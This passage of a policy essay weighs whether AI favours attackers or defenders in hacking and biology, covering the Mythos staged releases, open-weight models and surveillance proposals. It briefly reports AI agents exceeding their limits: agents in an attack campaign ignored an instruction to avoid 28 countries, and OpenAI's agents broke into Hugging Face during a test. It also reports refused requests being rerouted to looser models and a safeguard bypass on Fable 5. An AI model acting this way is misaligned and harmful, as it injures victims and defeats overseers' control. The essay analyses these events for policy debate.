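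That gap of about 12 points doesn't convert neatly into months, and a general index may overstate or understate how far open models lag in virology or hacking. But if the lag were a year, whatever help Mythos 5 without its safeguards could have given a well-resourced group in June 2026 would be available to anyone by the middle of 2027. People already seek out models with weaker safeguards. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, according to Business Standard, when Claude refused a request, an intermediary platform automatically passed it to other companies' models with looser rules. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator came back under new identities.

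The lag before capable models become public protects people from amateurs much more than from governments. A lone attacker has to wait for the release or trick a company into helping him, while a government with skilled hackers or its own AI developers can get access sooner.

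## Whether new technology favors attackers or defenders

When a capable AI model becomes public, defenders get it too. An amateur could ask it for help spreading a dangerous disease, but a vaccine company could use it to respond faster. How much danger the model adds depends partly on how it shifts the *offense-defense balance*, which is the resources needed for a successful attack compared with those needed to prevent or limit it.

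### Why war deaths don't measure the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, turned this idea into a ratio:

**balance = what the defender spends ÷ the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success**

If a city spends $10 million protecting its water system and a gang needs $100,000 to shut it down for a day, the ratio of defensive to offensive spending is 100. A higher ratio favors attackers. The ratio applies only to that gang, aim and level of spending, so the same city could be hard for an army to attack but easy for a hacker.

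Tabarrok (2023) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that new technology seldom shifts the balance much. His main evidence is that the share of people who die in war each year shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers haven't taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, but biological attacks haven't noticeably increased. Tabarrok suggests the balance rarely changes because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land he takes, and a hacker has to secure his own computers, so a tool that makes attacking easier also makes each attacker more vulnerable.

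War deaths are a poor measure of whether technology favors attackers or defenders, because strong defenses can make a war deadlier. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire stopped armies from advancing, and the fighting went on for four years and killed millions. When attacking is easy, a war may end quickly. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states choosing how heavily to arm and whether to attack. It finds that they do best when defense is strong and worst when offense has a moderate advantage, not when that advantage is greatest.

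Changes in territory might be a better measure than death tolls for wars of conquest. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than any four groups could have held in prehistory, so attackers have often succeeded. A flat long-run average also hides short periods in which one side could destroy another, and defenses that catch up a century later don't help people who have already been conquered.

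Defenders also change what they buy. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* gives the example of $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. To avoid losing its carriers, the navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than they do. If so, a shift towards attackers might appear in military budgets but not in death tolls. This assumes that a countermeasure exists and that the navy has time to buy it.

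Tabarrok's explanation is also weakest for the attackers Kaufman and Bostrom fear. One of his readers, Wei Dai, pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a disease isn't also a defender. Another, David Manheim, concluded that if the balance has been stable because attackers had something to protect, people should worry more about biology.

### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

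Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides invest more. If a country builds a wall along half its border, invaders can walk around it, so the money is largely wasted. Spending twice as much would cover the whole border and be much more than twice as valuable. France's Maginot Line, the chain of forts on its eastern border, didn't cover the border with Belgium, and the Germans used that gap to invade in 1940.

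They found the same effect in a simple model of *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker has discovered and the defenders haven't. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the two sides search for them independently. If attackers find *A* flaws and defenders find *D*, then on average

**flaws that only the attackers know = A × (10 − D) ÷ 10**

The middle column of the table applies this formula. The last column shows the results if defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, a complication that isn't in their paper.

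| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix all they find | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

At first, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to exploit. Eventually, defenders find all the flaws and leave attackers none. Better AI tools have the same effect as more investment because they let both sides find more flaws for the same effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automated searching to help attackers in the short run, other things being equal, and defenders in the long run. They added that defenders gain sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

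This pattern appears when defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and covering a point stops the attack there. Missile defense probably fails the first condition. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, then on average five out of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and 50 out of 100 get past 100. A ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, since they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover in place and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this far from certain. The pattern also fails if defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them, as in the last column of the table, because extra searching then helps the attackers indefinitely.

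### The race to fix software

Whether that is happening now depends on who gets the best tools first and how quickly fixes spread. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organizations use its Claude Mythos Preview model before the public could. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the organizations had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software.

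Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often rely on volunteers, had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The count came early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before its discoverer makes it public, so maintainers would probably fix more. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker Claude model.

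The delay continued, however. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records almost five months after the project began. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached its public ledger. The ledger marked 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even the higher number is under two percent of the findings. But many of the findings may matter less than Anthropic suggested. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the ledger. The security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted the data and criticized Anthropic for not releasing the details in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026).

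Attackers are also exploiting more software flaws, but only a small fraction of those disclosed. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google data in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google saw attackers use only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed that year. It counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. VulnCheck found that attackers were no more likely to use a flaw discovered by AI than any other, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*.

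Google's researchers think most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. A published fix shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, and AI may help them turn that information into an attack before everyone has installed the fix. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in a remote-access product, and one group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more had joined in within a week. Attackers may not even need a published fix. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the fix was available, knowing only roughly what the flaw was about. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that a flaw is useless to attackers once defenders know about it, and that is now less true.

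*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from a venture capital firm, describes an attack campaign using findings from GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet. At the end of August, a single operator directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program that many schools use. The agents built attacks on two bugs disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first real victim in under four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organizations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and did not follow an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

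Early access to the best models did not help these victims, because the attacker didn't need one of those models. The victims needed to install a fix within four days. The 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, as cited in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, found that the median organization took 43 days to finish installing patches, up from 32. A software company with a security team can use AI to get ahead of attackers, but a school that updates its print server once a term falls further behind.

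Google thinks attackers have also begun to find unknown flaws with AI. In May, it reported the first zero-day attack tool that it believed someone had developed with AI, and said it may have prevented a mass attack by finding the flaw in time. Its evidence was the style of the code, which included overly explanatory comments and an invented severity rating, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

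In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects AI eventually to make software harder to attack than ever, but warns of a "critical window of risk" before then. Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted this pattern. The evidence for the early period of risk is reasonably good. Whether software later becomes more secure depends on whether AI can speed up testing and installing fixes as much as it has sped up finding flaws, and whether programmers add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones.

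### Why disease is harder to defend against

Once someone releases a contagious disease, it spreads by itself, and defenders do nearly all the remaining work. They have to detect it, identify it, develop something that works against it, and deliver that to billions of people. If infections double every three days, a month's delay turns 100 cases into about 100,000.

Vaccines, like software fixes, take longer to deliver than to design. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but because of testing and manufacturing, the first Covid vaccines reached the public about eleven months after the sequence was published. AI may speed up design, but design was already fast. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days. That would be much faster, but if cases of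 a disease doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, enough in principle to go from one case to the whole world. People would change their behavior long before then, but even with a very fast vaccine, something else would have to slow the disease first.

Vaccines also protect only against particular diseases. Chris Said, another of Tabarrok's readers, pointed out that if it became easy to make new viruses, people might need hundreds of vaccines. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders can't cover every point of attack because there are too many possible diseases. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their reasoning suggests concentrating on how diseases spread. Cleaning the air, for example, works against all airborne diseases, including those nobody has seen before.

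Such measures needn't be perfect either. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect *R* people, defenders have to prevent a share of infections greater than

**1 − 1/R**

An epidemic dies out if enough people are immune. The share needed is two-thirds if *R*, the average number of people each case infects when no one is immune, is 3, and nine-tenths if it is 10. Defenders against disease can therefore leave some people unprotected, whereas a hacker needs only one gap. This is the main reason for optimism about defense in biology, although a more contagious disease would raise the share who must be immune.

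Several kinds of work follow from this reasoning. In early detection, Kaufman's field, some laboratories read all the genetic material in sewage samples instead of testing for known diseases, and look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. Reusable respirators keep for years and protect against any airborne germ, so governments could store them for the people who keep water, power and food supplies running. Far-UVC lamps produce ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air but barely penetrates skin, so they could stay on in occupied rooms. They work well in test chambers, but much less is known about how many infections they would prevent in real buildings. They also produce some ozone.

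Governments can easily outspend a small group on all this. The United States alone planned to spend around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, according to 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. Spending not aimed at attackers also helps. The same profile cites a modeling study that found that if the 1918 influenza returned today, an infected person would be about 90 percent less likely to die than in 1918.

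But governments often prepare for the last attack. US spending on biodefense rose from roughly $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, after the anthrax letters. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that a single anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the national medical stockpile's budget for a decade. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so that vaccine would be useless in an epidemic. In 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., canceled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that Moderna had produced so quickly. 80,000 Hours argues that governments are likely to prepare too little in general, because most of the people who benefit from preparation live in other countries or haven't been born yet, so they can't vote for it.

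### Three contests

Much of the argument about whether technology favors attackers mixes up three different contests. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay, explains that each pair of opponents has its own balance, and that strengthening the defender in one conflict can strengthen the attacker in another.

| Contest | Does the attacker have something to defend? | Who can spend more? |
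|---|---|---|
| State against state | Yes, its territory and people | Either, depending on the states |
| Small attacker against society | Often very little | The defender |
| State against its own people | Yes, its hold on power | The attacker |

Tabarrok's evidence and explanation fit the first contest best. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. The stalemate in Ukraine has persuaded many officers that defense now dominates the battlefield, according to an Army War College podcast (2026). That might be mildly reassuring about war, but it isn't evidence about a lone attacker with a virus.

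Success in the second contest can make the first more dangerous. The essay imagines a country that builds impenetrable walls against one neighbor. A second neighbor has a contagious weapon that it never dared to use, because the disease would have come back across the border. The walls would now keep the disease in, so the second neighbor can attack safely. The same reasoning could apply to real defenses against bioterrorism. Governments have avoided contagious weapons partly because they feared infecting their own people, and a government that had protected its people well enough would have less to fear. Sharing the same defenses with other countries would remove most of this advantage.

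The second contest also affects the third, because the state that protects people from small attackers is the one that could oppress them. The wealth that helps it stop terrorists would help it stop dissidents too, and many of the methods are the same. For example, a system that searches private messages for plots to spread disease can also search them for plans to protest.

During the Covid pandemic, a health code on people's phones in China determined whether they could travel or enter buildings. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, although they posed no health risk. Their rural banks had frozen their savings, and some had planned to protest. The city punished five officials after a public outcry, but the episode shows how easily local officials could turn a defense against disease into a way of controlling people.

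Other defenses don't give the state this power. Air filters don't record who breathes the air, and masks can make it harder for cameras to recognize protesters. Hong Kong's government banned masks at protests in 2019. Fixing software flaws protects dissidents as well as banks. TechInformed reports that in 2025, for the first time since Google began tracking zero-day attacks, it attributed more of them to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. Governments are the main customers for such tools, so they have a reason to want some flaws left unfixed.

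Early detection of disease could favor either attackers or defenders. A sewage sample from a whole city reveals almost nothing about any one resident, but a sample from a single building reveals more, and a test linked to a name reveals the most. More detailed testing helps health officials find the first cases sooner, but it also makes it easier for a government to use the same system to track particular people.

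## Rules on access to powerful AI and biological tools

People who expect small groups to be the next great killers want as few people as possible to have powerful AI and biological tools, while people who expect governments to remain the worst killers want many people to have them, so that no ruler or company gains an overwhelming advantage. Either policy does harm if the forecast behind it is wrong. That harm is hard to undo, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and officials may not give up powers they have grown used to.

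### Limits aimed at small groups

People who worry most about small groups usually want AI developers to build safeguards into their models and not to release the weights of the most capable ones. They also want companies to check orders for synthetic DNA, and they favor staged access, in which a developer gives trusted users a powerful new model before releasing it to the public.

DNA screening is the least disputed of these rules. Many biologists order DNA from companies, which can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer works at a real laboratory. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies do all such work, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard opposes licensing AI models but suggests securing sensitive places such as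 chemical laboratories. He concedes that if people could make a dangerous pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, securing every printer would be a big job, but he thinks it would be much smaller and less intrusive than controlling all the world's computers.

If the fear of small groups turns out to be exaggerated, DNA screening will have caused biologists some paperwork and delay. It gives officials little power to abuse because it covers a few companies and a narrow kind of order. But it offers little protection from a state weapons program with its own laboratories, or from an insider like Ivins who already has the pathogen.

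Safeguards on AI models have greater drawbacks. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block an answer or pass the user to a weaker model. These obstruct vaccine researchers, who ask many of the same questions as an attacker would. Developers also read conversations that look suspicious. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada, and OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the shooter's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, according to a report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The company's leaders decided that the posts didn't show a credible, imminent plan. Reading a customer's private conversations therefore didn't prevent the shooting. If OpenAI lowered its threshold for contacting the police,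 it would report more real plotters, but also many more people who would never hurt anyone.

### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 is a good test of staged access, because Anthropic explained its reasons and several groups objected. In April, it gave the first model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the roughly 50 organizations in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. The named launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. It reasoned that others would soon have similar models, possibly including people who wouldn't use them safely.

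Unauthorized users got around the restriction almost at once. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that they were using the model regularly that month, apparently just to try it out.

The White House objected next, turning down Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies. Officials thought Anthropic was short of computing power and that more users might limit the government's own access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, was already using the model. The government therefore kept the model from private defenders partly to protect its own access.

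Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would get access to the Claude Mythos preview if they met the company's security requirements. Many ran power, water, telecom or health services. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, and said it wouldn't release the model widely until it had much stronger safeguards.

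Canada's cybersecurity agency got access in the same expansion. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* reports that some critics saw the limits on access as a marketing ploy to make the model look indispensable. The expansion came a day after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Jon Ferguson, of the organization that runs Canada's internet domain, also suspected clever marketing, but he thought the episode showed how vulnerable Canada was without powerful AI of its own.

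Ten days later, the Trump administration gave foreign users more reason to worry by putting export controls on two models Anthropic had just released. Mythos 5 was available to vetted organizations, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, was available to everyone else. Anthropic shut off both. According to Masnick (2026) on the technology blog Techdirt, someone had found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government. Masnick mocked the investors who had warned that President Biden would shut down powerful AI models and now cheered when Trump did. Prominent security experts asked the administration to ease the limits, according to BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026).

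The government later lifted the controls. It let Fable back on the market after Anthropic promised more safeguards against hacking and terrorism, according to Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations and limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small number of vetted organizations, according to the announcements listed with Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

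Supporters of staged access can point to the thousands of flaws that defenders found before the public had the model. Nobody knows how many attacks this prevented. Staged access didn't protect the schools that a lone hacker broke into that August, because he used a cheap open-weight model. The case also supports those who fear governments, because within ten weeks a company's decision about its own product had become a decision for the White House. Arms-control scholars also worry about the companies. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that leading AI laboratories can now change global security faster than governments can write rules.

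### The case for many holders

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that history suggests technology's greatest risks come from the people who control it. This applies the argument from past death tolls to AI. Howard, who cofounded the machine-learning group fast.ai, used it that summer against proposals to license the most capable models.

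Howard argued that nobody can build a general-purpose model that people can't misuse, just as nobody can build such a computer or pen. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from the public and offer a restricted service instead. But people inside the company will still have the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing fear, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Anyone who wants power will then try to steal the model, pay to train another, or get a job at the company or the licensing agency. Howard thought the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world, and he warned that licensing laws might be impossible to undo.

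He would have governments regulate how people use AI, through liability for harm and rules for high-risk uses such as medicine. Companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would keep the models open to everyone. He argues that most people aren't malicious, and that experts across society, given full access, should detect and respond to threats better than a few employees of one company.

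The Mythos case fits Howard's prediction of a scramble for access rather well. His claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because models can't cause harm until someone uses them, has held up less well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Howard could answer that testing is a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside the laboratories, which is much of what he wanted to avoid.

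He also thought that controls on computing power were hopeless, since volunteers could link their gaming computers and train a model together. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest such training run so far has reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. It also cites an estimate that training one leading model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If so, governments could limit the training of the largest models without searching anyone's home.

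His argument is weakest where it relies on well-meaning people outnumbering attackers. A thousand programmers with a good model can fix flaws faster than one hacker can exploit them, provided that people install the fixes, but a thousand biologists can't undo the release of a contagious disease, however good their models are. Open access is therefore a much better defense against hackers than against the attackers Kaufman fears.

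### A few months' delay

Howard's coauthor Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor made a more moderate case in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They accept that AI can help attackers and that limits on access might help briefly. But they think publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, yet restricting them still took a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy. AI has no comparable bottleneck. A government determined to keep dangerous AI from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

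Kapoor and Narayanan give an example of such restrictions going wrong. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It proposed that every encryption product include a way in for the authorities, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example shows that officials can badly misjudge a technology and that a democracy can reverse the mistake. But encryption was never likely to kill a million people, so the example is weak evidence about restrictions on pathogens.

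By one definition, a government measure is extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The export controls on Mythos 5 fit all three criteria fairly well. The administration acted after a safeguard failed rather than after an attack, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the executive branch made the decision.

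If the delay is only a few months, however, restrictions can't do much to concentrate power either. A government that has a powerful model six months before everyone else gains an advantage, but probably not a permanent one. If officials try to stretch the delay into years, both the protection from small groups and the dangers Howard describes grow. Much of the dispute about open-weight models is therefore about how long governments should try to delay them.

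One proposal for a long delay is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. China and the United States would track all advanced AI chips, and after 2030 they would stop large companies from training new open-weight models. Companies would instead have to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable one. The planners expect about ten companies in three to six countries to each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. They want to protect people from both small groups and a single dominant government.

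Critics said the plan would create an Orwellian surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten compares it with the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections. Doctors find these rules maddening, but the rules haven't created a dictatorship. The chips covered by the plan cost about $40,000 each, so it wouldn't apply to people's laptops, and nobody would search a computer for an old open-weight model.

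The comparison is fair as far as surveillance goes. The post also admits a more serious danger: a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models but drop the requirement to share research. That would create the concentration of power Howard feared, with none of the planned protection. The plan depends on governments being willing to give up an advantage, and people who fear governments think few would do so.

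### Watching everyone

All of these limits would fail against a weapon as easy to make as the imagined bomb of glass, metal and a battery, and punishment wouldn't deter someone willing to die. Bostrom argues that a general solution would need police who can stop virtually every such attempt and a world authority that can make every country take part.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with what he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI software examines the wearer's movements and nearby objects, and if something looks suspicious, it sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and people and machines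 watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output, and that it might save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes.

He also discusses imprisoning people before they act. He thinks that after an easily made weapon had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack regardless of the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide, so a hundred innocent prisoners for each would make 800,000. Keeping to that number would mean wrongly imprisoning no more than one innocent person in 10,000. At an error rate of one in 100, there would be 80 million innocent prisoners.

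Bostrom thinks that governments could be too late if they wait for a clear danger before building the system. Building it would take years, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead, for example if a blogger explained how to turn a new scientific result into a weapon. Governments could instead build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would mean building "a system for turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could turn on for its own purposes. To reduce the risk, he suggests a design that works only if several independent bodies agree and that shows each official only the information they need.

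Every country would have to take part, since one unwatched plotter could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A country that refused in order to protect its citizens' privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates, and other countries would have grounds to complain. Bostrom writes that, for this argument, one superpower dominant enough to impose the system on everyone in an emergency would suffice. People who fear governments would see this as close to the worst possible arrangement.

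### Tabarrok's reply

Tabarrok, who also argued that new technology rarely shifts the balance between attack and defense, answered Bostrom in an essay on Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world. By these values he means political liberty, technological progress, and the belief that liberty promotes progress. He set aside the obvious objections to a world surveillance state, which concern privacy and freedom, and argued that it would increase the risk of catastrophe it is supposed to reduce.

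Such a state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would hunt down dissenters as well as plotters. Tabarrok thinks at least 15 percent of the world's people would strongly resent and resist it, and he notes that governments under pressure often blame a minority for their failures. Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of humanity as the devastation of civilization, so if the state killed all the resisters, it would cause the kind of disaster it was built to prevent.

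Resisting a government is very different from being killed by it, and Rummel's revised total of killings equals only about 3 percent of the people alive today. But single countries have reached Bostrom's threshold within their own borders. On Harff's lower estimate, the Khmer Rouge killed 1.2 to 1.3 million of perhaps 7.8 million Cambodians, or about 16 percent. A world government that killed the same share of its people would devastate civilization on Bostrom's definition, and no neighboring country could invade to stop it, as Vietnam stopped the Khmer Rouge.

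Tabarrok also expects the world state to build terrible weapons. Bostrom himself suggests that a world authority might keep some nuclear weapons in case a country that had given up its own tried to build them again. Tabarrok argues that the state's rulers would want to stay ahead of their subjects, so they would fund research on killer drones and new diseases while suppressing inventions that might make other people rich or independent. Nothing would keep the rulers loyal to the state's original purpose. Governments today subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming because the subsidies benefit small, well-organized groups, which would have even more to gain from capturing a world government.

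His alternative is faster progress by many independent inventors. If inventors find a dangerous invention and its antidote one at a time in random order, there is an even chance that the danger comes first. He argues that finding both together would leave no period when the danger exists without its antidote. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could deal with an engineered disease, as could policing.

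Several readers disputed Tabarrok's account of Bostrom. They pointed out that Bostrom doesn't claim the world is vulnerable, and that his argument for surveillance applies if some technology lets a single person kill billions. Bostrom calls this a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts in favor of surveillance but can be outweighed, and says he offers no judgment on whether such a system would be desirable overall. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was careless. He added that he was answering the narrower claim, and that surveillance would be a bad idea even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered.

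The readers are right about what Bostrom wrote, but their correction doesn't refute Tabarrok's objection, because Bostrom does say that the chance of a vulnerable world makes stronger surveillance more attractive. That reason for surveillance may no longer hold if Tabarrok is right that the surveillance state is likely to cause a catastrophe itself. The comparison then depends on whether an unstoppable weapon is more likely than a murderous world government, and neither Bostrom nor Tabarrok estimates both probabilities.

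They also disagreed about antidotes. One reader argued that inventing an antidote protects nobody until people have made it and distributed it everywhere, whereas a weapon may need to be used only once. Recent experience with software supports this, since organizations take weeks to install available fixes. Another reply was that if vaccines or masks could save everyone, the technology wouldn't create the kind of vulnerability that Bostrom meant. Tabarrok answered that this makes surveillance necessary only by definition. His complaint about the theory is fair, but in practice nobody would know beforehand whether a weapon had an affordable antidote.

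A third suggestion was that strict surveillance might be worthwhile for a limited, unusually dangerous period. Tabarrok replied that this works only if there is a reliable way to take back the surveillance powers afterwards, and that Bostrom proposes none.

Bostrom suggests more modest first steps, such as background checks for some laboratory workers, better tracking of dangerous materials, and more support for air filters and outbreak monitoring. Tabarrok grants that some modest international policing of the riskiest technologies could help. They agree more on near-term policy than on what governments should do if the worst weapon is developed.

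### Buying time

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Helen Toner agreed that AI could soon help people carry out disastrous attacks and that some would try. But she rejected a recent proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely.

Toner argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching last year's best model gets cheaper. A task that requires a world-class computing center can often be done a couple of years later on a laptop with a good gaming chip. A government can therefore find out who is building the most powerful AI by watching a few huge data centers, but to stop anyone from having a model that can help attack the power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the necessary equipment gets cheaper.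 She compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

She calls the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an *adaptation buffer*. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include screening DNA orders, teaching the operators of power and water systems about new threats, and stockpiling protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued that limits on the spread of AI become less feasible as more developers build it and also block good uses, so society should reduce the harm that a given level of access would do.

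A buffer helps only if people use it to prepare. Suppose preparing for a new ability takes 18 months and developers hold the model back for 12. If the work starts at once, people are exposed for six months after the release. If it starts only at release, they are exposed for the full 18 months, just a year later. Toner therefore supports short delays before open releases, which lengthen the buffer at the end, and tests that detect dangerous abilities early, which lengthen it at the beginning.

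A wrong forecast would do less harm under this position than under the others. A year's delay will have saved lives if small groups turn out to be dangerous. If they turn out to be harmless, it will have set researchers and businesses back somewhat, but the masks and fixes will still be useful against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals. The main risk is that a temporary rule becomes permanent, which could easily happen if each new model is more frightening than the last.

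Toner doesn't promise that this approach will work. She is not optimistic about humanity's chances if AI improves very quickly or several new threats arrive together. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps beginners make known pathogens. If the lag is a year or two, much of that buffer has now passed. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners, so the buffer may have begun later than she thought, but a trial of current models might find a benefit.

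Her distinction between the most powerful AI and AI at a fixed level of ability is awkward for those who fear small groups most. Limits on chips are useless against someone with eight of them in his basement, but much more realistic against a company or government that needs hundreds of thousands to train the next leading model. Controls on access can therefore restrain the largest actors for longer than the smallest, if anyone can enforce them against the governments that would write the rules.

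## Limits on governments and defenses against both dangers

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision, and the government labeled the company a security risk. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the label was legal.

### The Pentagon's demand

Both sides accept most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The department could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits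 were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered. Officials didn't seem worried by the limits at the time. They gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

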